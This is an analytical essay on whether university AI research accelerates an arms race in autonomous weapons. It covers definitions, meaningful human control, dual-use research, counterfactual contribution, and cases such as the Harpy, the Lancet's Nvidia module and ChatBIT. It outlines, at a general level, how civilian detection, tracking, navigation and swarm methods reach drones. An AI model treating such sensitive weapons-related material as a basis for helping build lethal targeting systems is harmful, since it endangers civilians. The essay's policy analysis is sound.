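# University AI research, autonomous weapons and the fear of an arms race

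## Autonomous weapons, dual-use research and arms races

Armed forces now build artificial intelligence (AI) into drones, missiles and command software, and many of these systems rely on methods that civilian researchers, many of them in universities, developed for other purposes. AI researchers have disagreed for about a decade over whether universities thereby help to drive an arms race, and whether they could stop if they wanted to. In 2018, for example, the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), a leading South Korean research university, came under pressure over a defence AI centre it had opened with the arms company Hanwha Systems. In an *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* (2018), more than fifty researchers announced that they would boycott the whole university until its president ruled out autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human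 control". KAIST denied any plan to build such weapons, the president gave the assurance, and the signatories called off the boycott within days, as Times Higher Education reported in *Korean university ‘killer robots’ boycott called off* (2018).

Both sides argued in terms that specialists still dispute, beginning with the weapons themselves.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by a human operator. The US Department of Defense uses nearly the same words in Directive 3000.09. Its definition, quoted by DefenseScoop in *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), also covers weapons that an operator can override but that can strike without the operator. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*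 (2026), the American categories depend on the operator's role in choosing targets, not on how advanced the technology is. A crude drone that selects its own tank to attack is therefore autonomous, but a sophisticated missile that steers itself to a tank a soldier has selected is not.

A definition of this kind covers some old weapons. In *AI: Seek and Destroy*, Carrer, Del Monte and Signorelli (2026) cite the Mark 60 CAPTOR of 1979, an American seabed mine that fired a torpedo when its sensors confirmed a target within range. They object that the usual definition groups it with a modern AI system that chooses targets. The Pentagon's directive exempts mines by name, which seems to support their objection.

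Governments have spent years negotiating wording on autonomous weapons in a group of experts (the GGE on LAWS) under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular arms. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) that the group dropped the word "identify" from its draft in May 2025 and restored it that December. The December version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. In September 2026, 128 countries agreed on a final text, according to an AFP report in The Express Tribune, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The text is not binding. The convention's review conference that November did not produce a mandate to negotiate a treaty, because the United States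 and Russia opposed one, as Jurist reported in *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

The standard old example is the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, or single-use attack drone, from around 1990. A crew launches it towards an area without knowing where the enemy's air-defence radars are. The drone circles, searches for radar emissions and compares each signal with a stored library of hostile systems. If the match is close enough, it crashes into the emitter. If the radar stops emitting, it breaks off the attack. Nobody chooses the particular radar, but, as Sari points out, people have already decided that an active hostile radar is a lawful target, which signatures belong in the library and how close a match must be.

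Russia's V2U is a recent counterpart. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* dates its deployment to February 2025 and reports that Ukrainian intelligence called it an autonomous loitering munition. Its sensors and software keep it working where jamming cuts the radio link, and it can reportedly find, select and attack a target without an operator.

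The two generations differ largely in how a weapon recognises its target. The Harpy compares radar signals, which are narrow and distinctive, with a fixed list. A drone that searches for vehicles or people relies on a model trained on images. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) warn that such models can fail abruptly outside the conditions of their training, as when a targeting model trained in forests misidentifies vehicles in a desert. This change also involves universities, because image recognition, unlike libraries of hostile radar signatures, is a central subject of open academic research.

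### Degrees of human control

Weapons range from remotely controlled to fully autonomous. At one end, a pilot flies a drone over a radio link and gives the order to strike. A semi-autonomous weapon, usually called "human in the loop", attacks only a target or specific group of targets that an operator has selected, though it may find its own way there. Some guided missiles work like this. An operator-supervised weapon, or "human on the loop", selects and attacks targets itself while a person watches and can stop it. A fully autonomous weapon, or "human out of the loop", does this without needing anyone to watch.

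In 2021 an American general said that, as he understood current policy, any lethal strike on a person needed a human in the decision. A defence news site wrongly reported this as official policy. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, pointed out in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that the phrase "human in the loop" appeared nowhere in Pentagon policy. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons instead requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service, broader human decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon can meet this requirement without manual control.

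In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) complain that "human in the loop", which used to imply a person steering by hand, now also covers a person who presses "go" with very little insight into what the system is doing or why.

The term "fully autonomous" is no clearer, because a weapon that can operate by itself may not be used that way. The American company Anduril's Altius drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision on whether to strike. Just Security therefore treats it as a potentially autonomous weapon that its users reportedly operate as a semi-autonomous one. After a 2021 UN report on Libya's civil war, some analysts concluded that the Turkish Kargu-2 drone had attacked retreating forces there with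 no data link to an operator and so had been fully autonomous. The manufacturer, STM, disputes that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, is inconsistent on whether such weapons are in use. It states that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy in a drone, with the V2U coming closest, but some pages later that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine.

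Many campaigners prefer the standard of meaningful human control to a label such as "autonomous". The standard requires a person to understand and decide each use of force well enough to answer for it. People dispute how much understanding that takes and what counts as one use of force, and the Harpy shows why. The law of armed conflict requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that only humans may make such legal judgments. On this view, the people using an autonomous weapon must make these judgments when they activate it, for every strike it might carry out over its whole area and period of operation.

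Sari replies that the duty to verify concerns a particular object, and there is no particular object yet when the weapon is activated, so the machine has to do some of the verifying later. He argues that the ICRC's premise would make every autonomous weapon unlawful. The ICRC itself does not draw that conclusion, since it wants to ban only unpredictable and anti-personnel systems and restrict the rest.

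Meaningful human control forbids the Harpy if a person must decide on each strike against a particular object, but permits it and many newer weapons if the crew's decision about area, time and type of target is enough. The promise that ended the KAIST boycott also used the phrase "meaningful human control", so what it ruled out depends on which reading applies.

### Dual-use research and the route to a weapon

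Dual-use research produces results that serve both civilian and military purposes. It is common in AI. Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2024) name facial recognition, navigation and robotics as fields with innately dual-use algorithms, and in a 2025 paper they describe the gap between civilian and military applications of AI as unusually small. But the term groups together researchers in quite different positions.

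A group that finds a better way of training neural networks in general is doing basic research with no user in mind. Any later use, in a hospital or in a missile, results from other people's work. A laboratory that teaches a drone to count cattle is doing applied research for a civilian user. If an army retrains the published software on pictures of tanks, it is adopting civilian research for military use, and may do so without the laboratory ever knowing.

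When a military pays for research, the researchers know who wants the result and often why, but the result need not be a weapon. Defence ministries also fund mathematics with no foreseeable application, and Toby Walsh, the AI professor who organised the KAIST boycott, told Times Higher Education that clearing a minefield was "a perfect job for a robot". The source of funding is a better guide to what the researchers could have foreseen than to what the research contains.

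Several stages separate any of this work from a weapon in service. For a drone that recognises armoured vehicles, basic researchers might publish a general method, such as a neural network that learns to recognise objects in pictures. Applied research then adapts the method to recognise vehicles from the air, on a processor small and efficient enough to fly. A prototype combines that software with an airframe, a camera, a flight controller and a warhead. The work usually leaves the university at this stage, because developers need military images, explosives and a test range. Engineers then make the prototype reliable and cheap enough to produce in quantity, while the armed forces test it, write rules for its use and train crews. The weapon is fielded only when units have it and are allowed to use it.

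States can put checks along this route. According to the Congressional Research Service, three senior officials in the United States must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding, though the deputy secretary of defense may waive the review when the need is urgent. If machine learning changes how the system operates, it must be tested again.

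War can change the usual order of development. Ukraine's Delta began in 2016 as a digital map that volunteers drew for soldiers in the Donbas. According to Bondar and Mande, it grew one application at a time as the fighting required. It now combines drone video, satellite data and other reports into one picture of the battlefield. Delta is not itself a weapon, but it helps coordinate the drones that carry out most strikes. Software like this can go into use at the front without being manufactured, so there are fewer points at which anyone could stop it.

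### Arms races and ordinary modernisation

An arms race is a rivalry in which states build up weapons faster than they otherwise would because each is responding to the other. Ordinary military modernisation does not depend on what rivals buy. For example, an army may replace worn-out equipment, or buy drones because they cost less than crewed aircraft.

A steep rise in spending does not show which of the two is happening. Bondar and Mande report that the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group started in late 2025 with a budget of $225 million, and that the Pentagon requested roughly $54 billion for fiscal year 2027. To call that racing, one would have to show that the Pentagon would have requested less if Russia and China had done less.

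Both practical problems and arms-race reasoning are on record as motives for autonomy. A typical strike with one small drone in Ukraine takes three to six people, and most drones fail if jamming cuts the link to the operator. An army with those problems wants autonomy even if its enemy has none. The arms-race reasoning appears in statements by Pentagon officials that the United States may be compelled to develop lethal autonomous weapons if its competitors do. Bondar and Mande themselves reason this way when they call for American forces to start experimenting now because Russia is learning from every engagement.

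Uncertainty may add to the risk of an arms race. Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2025) argue that governments that cannot tell how much autonomous weapons will matter may overestimate them to avoid investing too little. They describe reciprocal investment among rivals as a risk but do not measure it.

### Insulation

Insulation is any arrangement meant to keep university work from contributing to weapons. Its forms are boycotts and refusals by researchers, the separation of weapons laboratories from universities, civil clauses (a university's own rules limiting its research to civilian or peaceful purposes), the refusal of a whole country's scientists to do military research, and controls on publication, exports, licences and the use of weapons.

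Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2024) want universities to declare publicly how much military collaboration they accept, and advise governments against restricting basic AI research. These recommendations are compatible only if a university can set a limit that still makes a difference somewhere between the general method and the finished weapon.

Two questions remain, whether university research speeds up an arms race in autonomous weapons and whether a university can keep its work out of one. A yes to the first does not settle the second. The first also has two parts, because research might lead to a weapon sooner without prompting any state to join a race, and companies and government laboratories might sustain a race whatever universities did.

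## The argument that university research speeds an arms race

The case against university research rests on five claims, each dependent on the one before. The best-known letters and papers argue for some of these claims but don't address others. They offer the least support for the claim that autonomous weapons would have come later, or been less capable, without the research.

### The five claims

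1. Civilian research produces methods that are useful in weapons. For this to hold, software that recognises vehicles for a self-driving car must still work, after some adaptation, on a small drone whose targets are trying to hide. The claim is false if weapons makers have to develop their own methods from scratch.
2. Armed forces take those methods up. Demonstrations are not enough here, because many prototypes never enter service. If testing rules, cost or distrust keep civilian methods out of fielded weapons, the argument stops at this point.
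3. Without the research, the weapons would have come later or been worse. Nobody can confirm this by taking a weapon apart, since it concerns something that did not happen. It is false if a company, a government laboratory or another country would have supplied the same method at about the same time.
4. Rivals respond by building up weapons faster than they otherwise would. Evidence that they would have bought the same weapons anyway would refute this.
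5. The response makes war likelier or harder to control. The claim fails if autonomous weapons deter attacks, or if they spare lives in each war without making wars more frequent.

The full argument holds only if all five claims are true. A reader who thinks each claim is 80 per cent likely, given the ones before it, should give the whole argument about a one-in-three chance (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Part of it can still hold if one claim fails. For example, even if rivals do not respond, university research may give one army more dangerous weapons.

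The claim about timing and quality concerns counterfactual contribution, which is how much sooner a weapon arrives, or how much better it is, because of a given piece of research. Suppose that in 2020 a university group publishes a method for recognising vehicles from the air, and in 2024 an army fields a drone that uses it. If a company would otherwise have published the same method in 2021, and the army would then have fielded the drone in 2025, the group's contribution is one year. If the army had to wait until 2024 anyway for a cheap enough processor, the contribution is zero, even though every drone uses the group's method. The contribution also depends on how much research is being considered, since an army might easily replace one group's work but not the work of all universities.

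In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe ask to what extent attackers and defenders would have obtained the same knowledge if nobody had published it, which they call "counterfactual possession". In the case of a state using AI to write disinformation, they ask whether the state employs researchers who could have done the work themselves. If it does, it gains little from someone else's paper. The same reasoning suggests that open university research helps small states and armed groups more than it helps the United States and China, which have many such researchers. It may therefore do more to spread autonomous weapons than to speed up a race between the great powers.

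### From the 2015 open letter to the position papers

In February 2013 the campaign group Human Rights Watch asked Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, to support a ban on "killer robots". Russell (2022) recalls in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* that he first thought of a code of conduct for his own profession, with a rule such as "Do not design algorithms that can decide to kill humans". He was soon addressing governments instead. By 2015, when he spoke to diplomats in Geneva, all the component technologies for autonomous weapons existed. Software on self-driving cars could track people and vehicles, quadcopters could fly in formation through narrow windows, and remotely piloted drones already carried weapons. Russell adds that a weapon is in many ways easier to design than a self-driving car, because a car cannot make any mistakes, while an army can accept a weapon that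 works 80 per cent of the time and send three in case one fails.

That July, AI researchers published the *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) through the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Russell counts 4,667 AI researchers and nearly 27,000 other people who signed it. The signatories warned that a global arms race was "virtually inevitable" if any major military power pushed ahead with AI weapons. They argued that autonomous weapons need no rare raw materials, so all significant military powers could mass-produce them cheaply, and terrorists and warlords would eventually buy them on the black market. They wanted a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control.

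They did not name universities or civilian research as a cause of the race. They took the technology as given and expected a major power's decision to start the race. They mentioned AI researchers only as people who did not want others to tarnish their field, and compared them with the chemists and biologists who had supported treaties against chemical and biological weapons. Russell still says he is not arguing against defence research in general, and he thinks scientists have some obligation to help those who are willing to die to protect them.

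In 2018, researchers boycotting the South Korean university KAIST wrote that they regretted that a prestigious institution "looks to accelerate the arms race". Their letter is reproduced in Conn (2018), *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute*. Toby Walsh, who had helped to publish the 2015 letter warning of such a race, said that it had now begun. But the boycotters objected to a defence centre that KAIST had opened with an arms company, so they did not need to show that civilian research ends up in weapons.

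In a pledge from the same year, more than 220 organisations, including University College London and Google DeepMind, promised not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Six Experts Explain the Killer Robots Debate*. This pledge is similarly limited, since a university could apparently keep it and still publish methods that weapons makers use.

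Civilian research is more prominent in a 2024 paper by Riley Simmons-Edler, Ryan Badman, Shayne Longpre and Kanaka Rajan, of Harvard and MIT. They presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences, and their slides, *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapon Systems Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, summarize the argument, which is mainly political. If machines replace soldiers, an aggressor spends money on a war but does not lose its own troops, so its government has less to fear from voters when it starts one. Rivals might also shoot at each other's robots "casually" and end up in a larger conflict. And a country that cannot deter its enemy by destroying robots may attack civilians instead.

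The four researchers expect the weapons to spread, because the software can run on a small processor inside the weapon, without large models or a data centre. They point out that Russia has fielded many such weapons in Ukraine despite heavy sanctions. They also expect military interest to reshape AI research. This part of their argument is more about how an arms race would harm universities than about how universities would cause one. A country with better machine learning has an edge in war, so its government has a reason to prefer secret research to published research and to restrict the people who do it, as governments did with nuclear scientists during the Cold War.

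Their recommendations are milder than the title suggests. They ask universities to treat military money as they treat corporate money and to draw clear boundaries between civilian and military work, but not to refuse all military money. They think it is too late to lock the field down, and they reject restrictions on software and hardware as a solution. Unlike the signatories of 2015, they do not rely on a ban, because too many of the weapons exist and armies find them too useful.

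The follow-up paper, which Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan wrote with Jean Dong of Harvard and Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College, comes closer to the full argument. Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2025) write that many military AI systems rely on models and tools from civilian research, often without the researchers' knowledge, and that rivals may match each other's investment in these systems. They add that control could be lost if an autonomous patrol on a tense border mistook warning shots for an attack and fired back, or if governments unsure what their new weapons could do sought out a conflict to test them in. Yet they accept that "some collaboration is inevitable" between universities and the military. They ask institutions to disclose military funding and to protect students from being drawn into classified work without a clear choice.

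Both are position papers, which assemble evidence for a view without testing it. The 2025 paper, for instance, lists 26 military AI systems from nine countries, developed by companies, armed forces and government agencies, with no university among the developers. The list shows that many states are building such systems, but not whether the underlying methods came from universities or elsewhere. It also offers no comparison to show whether any of the 26 would have come later without university research.

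### Whether others would have supplied the methods

Critics of the 2015 letter doubted that anyone could keep these weapons from being built. Evan Ackerman, an editor at the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum, made that argument within days of its publication, and Gizmodo's *Why the Argument Against a Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Falls Flat* quotes him at length. He was writing about a ban, but his argument applies even more strongly to a university acting alone.

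Companies want machines that can see and steer, for cars and warehouses as well as for weapons, and they would pay to develop them whether or not a particular university helped. Government laboratories and researchers in many countries work on the same problems, so an army that cannot get a method from one source can soon get it from another. If Russell is right that all the components existed by 2015, research since then may have made autonomous weapons better or cheaper, but it did not make them possible. On this view, any one university's withdrawal from the research would now make almost no difference to the development of these weapons.

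People who worry about civilian research sometimes strengthen this objection without meaning to. Patrick Lin, a philosopher who directs an ethics group at California Polytechnic State University, told Gizmodo that "it's a short hop from innocent research to weaponization". Simmons-Edler and colleagues also see only a small gap between civilian and military AI. If civilian research is that easy to turn into weapons, an army can draw on many different laboratories, so evidence that civilian AI is useful in weapons is also, to some degree, evidence that no particular laboratory is necessary.

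Defenders of the argument can reply that even a delay is useful because it gives diplomats time to agree on limits. They can also point out that if every group relies on the objection that others would do the work anyway, it excuses all of them. If ten groups could each have supplied a method, no single group's refusal would have prevented it, but the method would not exist if all ten had refused. Universities also train the researchers whom companies and government laboratories would need to do the work instead.

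These replies defend university research as a whole well, but they are a weaker defense of a single university. Individual universities or researchers make most decisions to stay out of weapons work.

In *No Consolation For Kalashnikov*, published in Philosophy Now, the philosopher John Forge argues that scientists who do weapons research lose control of what becomes of it. The scientists of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, discovered how to set off a bomb by implosion. That design is now part of a huge stock of thermonuclear weapons, whatever its inventors intended. Forge is inclined towards refusing war research under any circumstances, and his argument gives a scientist a reason to refuse even if a colleague would do the same work. But it gives no reason to expect that refusing will slow an arms race, and it concerns weapons research,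 not civilian research that others adapt for weapons.

### Whether rivalry comes before research

Other critics think the argument reverses cause and effect. In their view, governments pay for military research because they fear their rivals, and scientists follow the funding. Geist (2016), in *It's already too late to stop the AI arms race*, held that a race was already well under way because of the historical connection between AI research and defence. Moshe Vardi, then editor-in-chief of the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, took a similar view of computing in general in *On Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. The internet grew out of a network that the US Department of Defense had funded, and Vardi asked whether anyone really believed that AI could be exempt from military use.

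If these critics are right, a university that withdraws doesn't reduce the demand for autonomous weapons, because a government that feels threatened will pay someone else to develop them. War increases that demand, as jamming has done in Ukraine. The 2015 letter fits this account rather well, since its signatories expected a race to begin when a major power pushed ahead with developing the weapons, not when a laboratory published a paper.

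Military rivalry and research can each drive the other. Rivalry can lead governments to fund research, and the results can then alarm a rival government that had not thought the weapon possible. To defeat the argument, critics have to show that research adds nothing to the rivalry, which is much harder than showing that rivalry leads to funding. The order of events gives some evidence. Military demand did not produce a method if civilians developed it without military money and armies noticed it only afterwards, but when an army commissioned the method, the critics' view that rivalry drove the research is the better explanation.

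Geist also thought it was too late to prevent a race, and wanted AI researchers to help manage it by monitoring new weapons and opening informal diplomatic contacts. Walsh had already answered a version of this objection in *We should not dismiss the dangers of killer robots so quickly* (The Conversation, August 2015). He noted that China and the United States had both developed blinding lasers before a UN ban took effect in 1998, and that armies had anti-personnel mines long before the Ottawa Treaty prohibited them. Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2024) are less hopeful. They argue that the weapons states agree to ban tend to be inhumane and not very effective, and that autonomous weapons are not inherently either. Even if Walsh is right, his examples are treaties made by governments, so they offer little support for the idea that universities could have achieved the same by withdrawing.

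Whether a race exists at all is also disputed. Paul Scharre challenged the letter's prediction in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. He observed that both critics and proponents of military AI had adopted "AI arms race" as a catchphrase. In 2018 a senior Pentagon official used the phrase while calling for more American investment in AI. Researchers who warn of a race may therefore help officials argue for joining one.

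### What would count as evidence

Finding civilian code inside a fielded drone would show that the research was useful and that an army adopted it, but not whether the manufacturer had an alternative. Records of who paid for the research, and when, are better evidence of whether military demand came first. Showing that rivals are responding to each other requires their budgets and, ideally, their stated reasons for spending.

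The claim about war is harder to test. Ackerman expected robots to become at least as good as soldiers at identifying enemy combatants, so that fewer people would die. Russell objects that such arguments assume armies will use autonomous weapons much as they use drones today. If armies use them more often, or against different targets, far more civilians could die even if each strike is more accurate. Tests of accuracy cannot settle that disagreement, because it depends on how often governments choose to fight.

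Refusals are the closest thing to an experiment on the counterfactual contribution of university research. When a university adopts a civil clause, or a whole country's scientists decline military research, we can ask whether any weapon came later as a result. If one university's refusal delayed nothing, that would suggest the university had little power to slow weapons development alone, but it would not show what would happen if most universities refused together.

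## How published methods and open code reach weapons

Weapons leave wreckage, so the claims that civilian research is useful in weapons and that armies adopt it are easier to check than the rest of the argument. Investigators can open a drone that failed to explode, identify its processor and occasionally read its software. They can rarely tell which paper the software came from. They can usually trace a function, such as recognising a vehicle in a video, from university laboratories to the battlefield, but not a particular piece of code.

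### Detection, tracking, navigation and coordination

Object detection means finding and naming the objects in a picture. A neural network learns to do this from many labelled pictures, then draws boxes around the objects in new ones and gives each a label and a confidence score. In 2014 a group at Berkeley published R-CNN, which examined about two thousand regions of every picture separately and was accurate but slow. YOLO ("You Only Look Once"), from the University of Washington, followed soon afterwards and processed the whole picture in one pass, quickly enough for live video. Its lead author, Joseph Redmon, released the code and later gave up computer-vision research over its uses. Speed matters on a drone, which has a small processor and little time. The Turkish company STM advertises object detection in its Kargu drone. According to STM, as reported by Carrer and colleagues, the Kargu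 can use onboard computer vision and target recognition to attack fixed or moving targets without a pilot.

In 2010, David Bolme and colleagues at Colorado State University published a fast method for tracking, which means following one object from frame to frame in a video. A user draws a box around an object in the first frame, and the software builds a filter that responds strongly to that patch of the image. The software searches each new frame for the strongest response, moves the box there, and adjusts the filter as the object turns or the light changes. The method works equally well on a tank and a bus, because it never classifies the object. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes a similar ability in Russian and Ukrainian drones, which can store an image of a target and stay locked on it after losing contact with the operator.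 The institute does not count these drones as fully AI-enabled, because a person still has to tell one target from another.

Universities and armed forces have both developed ways to navigate without satellite signals. When jamming blocks those signals, a drone can still work out its position from its camera. From the early 1990s, roboticists at Oxford and other universities developed methods for a robot to map an unfamiliar place while estimating its own position on the map. Another approach compares the camera's view with pictures of the ground loaded before launch. Armed forces were ahead of civilian robotics in this approach, which American Tomahawk cruise missiles already used in the 1991 Gulf War. Ukrainian experts found stored terrain images in a Russian Molniya drone that struck the city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, according to Meduza (2026), which summarised an investigation by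 The New York Times.

Methods for coordinating many vehicles come partly from computer animation. In 1987 Craig Reynolds, a programmer at the computer company Symbolics, showed that simulated birds form a convincing flock if each one avoids collisions, matches its neighbours' speed and direction, and stays close to them. The flock has no leader, which suits drones because losing one doesn't stop the others. By 2018 researchers at Eötvös Loránd University in Budapest had flown thirty drones outdoors this way. Simmons-Edler and colleagues (2025) list Hivemind, software from the American company Shield AI that coordinates drone swarms, among deployed military systems.

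None of these examples proves that a weapon's developers used a particular paper. Engineers at an arms company may have read the civilian work, copied its code or solved the problem independently. But working civilian solutions for at least detection, tracking and coordination were public before these weapons appeared.

### The Lancet and its Nvidia module

The Lancet, a Russian loitering munition, shows how hard it is to infer a weapon's autonomy from a list of its parts. Simmons-Edler and colleagues use it as an example in both of their papers. In 2025 they described it as a drone that "independently identifies and crashes into targets", but added that its autonomous targeting is only reported.

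ZALA Aero, an affiliate of the arms maker Kalashnikov, produces the Lancet drone. Spencer Faragasso's *Russian Lancet-3 Kamikaze Drone Filled with Foreign Parts*, published by the Institute for Science and International Security, reports that a crew of two launches it from a catapult and that it carries one to three kilograms of explosive up to about 40 kilometres. Many of its parts are ordinary commercial products. The Czech electric motor is popular with model-aeroplane hobbyists, and tape covers the maker's logo in some photographs. The satellite receiver is Swiss. The part that matters for autonomy is a Jetson TX2, a small computer that the American company Nvidia sells for running neural networks on robots and other devices.

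The evidence that the Lancet drone contains an NVIDIA Jetson TX2 computer is good. In March 2023 Ukrainian experts took apart a captured drone, and an activist, Pavlo Kashchuk, posted photographs of its interior on Facebook. Sundries' *Russian kamikaze drone “Lancet” equipped with NVIDIA Jetson TX2 computer* reported that they showed the Jetson. In March 2026 Ukrainian military intelligence published its own analysis of Lancet parts and again named Jetson modules, as ArmyInform reported in *Ukraine’s Military Intelligence Releases Detailed Information on Russian Loitering Munitions* (2026).

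The computer's function is much less certain. Faragasso states in his key findings that it lets the drone seek and track objects autonomously, but in the body of his report he writes only that the Lancet "reportedly" attacks targets by itself, citing a Forbes article. He also writes that such a module could help the drone identify possible targets and pass the information to an operator on the ground, which would not make the drone autonomous. According to Israel Noticias, ZALA's director said in a television interview in July 2023 that the Lancet used specific algorithms and not artificial intelligence.

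Videos from the operators' screens give some idea of how the software behaves. *Ukraine raises concerns over AI-powered “Lancet” drone*, a Defence Blog article, describes one in which the operator holds an object inside a large square. A green border then appears around the object with the message "target acquired", and the crosshair stays fixed on it until the strike. The software appears to be tracking a target that a person chose, but a video cannot show whether it was steering the drone or only highlighting the object for the operator.

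By February 2024 the box and the message had disappeared from new videos. David Hambling, a journalist who follows drones closely, concluded that the Russians had introduced the software too early and withdrawn it. Breaking Defense reported in *The revolution that wasn’t* that three drone specialists thought he was probably right. One of them, Alexander Kott, a former chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory, doubted that independent confirmation was possible.

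Two accounts from 2026 differ on whether newer Lancets need an operator. After debris from one fell in central Kyiv, the military analyst Oleksii Hetman said on television that such drones search for targets using stored images and need no control signals, according to TSN's *How AI-guided Lancet drone reached central Kyiv*. Ukrainian military intelligence reported that an operator guides the Lancet in real time and that Russia is "attempting" to add elements of autonomous targeting. The agency's account is more persuasive because the agency publishes these analyses to win support for sanctions and so has little reason to play down what the drone can do.

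There is therefore strong evidence that Lancets carry a commercial AI computer, fair evidence that some have tracked a target an operator picked, and weak evidence that any has picked its own target. On present evidence, the Lancet is at most a semi-autonomous weapon.

The strike on Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 is better evidence of a weapon selecting its own target. Russian drones attacked a gas station, and one killed a 19-year-old student and two men. Investigators found that the Molniya drones used against the city had cameras but no antennas. The drone that killed the three was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. The drones carried Nvidia Jetson Orin computers, which cost a few hundred dollars each. The computer in the drone that struck the city was not encrypted, so experts could examine its code and see what kinds of target it was trained to recognise. They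 believe that an operator programmed the drone to fly to the gas station and that the software then searched for a target, such as a propane tank.

This account depends heavily on Ukrainian officials. Reporters photographed the Nvidia modules in two other drones, but their article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. A person had chosen the gas station, and the drone selected only an object within it. Flying in a group without radio does not prove that the drones were coordinating, since each could have been following its own programme.

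### Patents and contracts

Investigators can learn about individual weapons from wreckage. Other researchers have used patents to study how much a whole field of research contributes. In 2025 Pratyusha Ria Kalluri of Stanford University, Abeba Birhane of Trinity College Dublin and colleagues published a study in Nature of how computer-vision research is used. They analysed more than 19,000 papers from the field's leading conference between 1990 and 2020 and more than 23,000 patents that cite them, according to the journal's press summary on Nature Asia (2025).

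The researchers read and coded 100 papers and 100 patents by hand. They used software to search the rest for surveillance-related words from a list they had drawn up, according to *How the "Surveillance AI Pipeline" Literally Objectifies Human Beings*, a 404 Media article about an early version of the study. In the hand-coded sample, 90 per cent of the papers and 86 per cent of the patents extracted data about people. In the early version, 68 per cent specifically made it possible to extract data about human bodies or body parts, and only 1 per cent claimed to target nothing human. The number of papers that contributed to surveillance patents rose fivefold from the 1990s to the 2010s.

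"Extracting data about people" is a broad category that includes a self-driving car detecting a pedestrian in order to avoid her. Luca Soldaini, one of the researchers, replies that such cars still film people without their consent and that police have asked for the footage. The sample is also small, so the 90 per cent figure has a margin of error of about six points. The fivefold rise is in the number of papers, and the conference grew greatly over those decades, so part of the increase may reflect a larger field. An earlier study by CSET, a security research centre at Georgetown University, used a narrower definition, covering algorithms such as facial recognition that someone could use to watch individuals or groups. CSET cautioned that only a small part of computer-vision research may relate to any particular use.

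The study is relevant to weapons because a security camera that follows a person down a street and a drone that hunts a person need the same functions. Still, surveillance patents are only indirect evidence about weapons. Companies patent many things they never build, and a patent may cite a paper to show what people already knew, even if the inventor did not need it. Armies and arms companies keep much of their work secret, so public patents miss a large part of weapons development. An army that downloads published code also leaves no citation.

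Military contracts are closer to the weapons themselves. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) collected 2,857 notices in which the Chinese military announced the winners of AI-related contracts in 2023 and 2024. The contracts range from drones and vision models to logistics systems. Several contracts won by universities match the functions described above. Beijing University of Technology won one for a hardware prototype for cooperative swarm navigation, East China Normal University won one for software that models the surroundings of unmanned vehicles, and Tsinghua University won one for software that generates virtual targets for drones.

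McFaul and colleagues point out that such contracts are not for basic research and have clear military applications. But the contracts are evidence of universities working directly for an army, not of an army adopting civilian research. The notices also leave out classified contracts, and the researchers do not claim that the notices represent everything the Chinese military buys.

### Open weights: from Llama to DeepSeek

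Adoption is easier to see with language models, because researchers who adapt one usually name it. When a company releases a model with open weights, anyone can download the parameters it learned in training and fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples from their own subject. Fine-tuning costs far less than building a model from scratch.

In June 2024 six Chinese researchers described building ChatBIT, a military AI system, on Llama 2 13B, a model that the American company Meta had released. Two of their three institutions belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese military's leading research body. ChatBIT was meant to gather and process intelligence and support operational decisions, as Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported for Reuters in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*. The researchers wrote that it outperformed some models roughly 90 per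 cent as capable as OpenAI's GPT-4, but didn't explain how they had measured this or whether anyone was using the system. They hoped to apply it later to strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions.

Joelle Pineau, then a vice president at Meta and a professor at McGill University, doubted the Chinese researchers had achieved much. They had used only 100,000 records of military dialogue, which Pineau called "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of words and word fragments on which companies train large models. The comparison is a little unfair, because the researchers were fine-tuning a model Meta had already trained, which takes far less data than training one from scratch. Still, 100,000 records would not by themselves make a model reliable in war.

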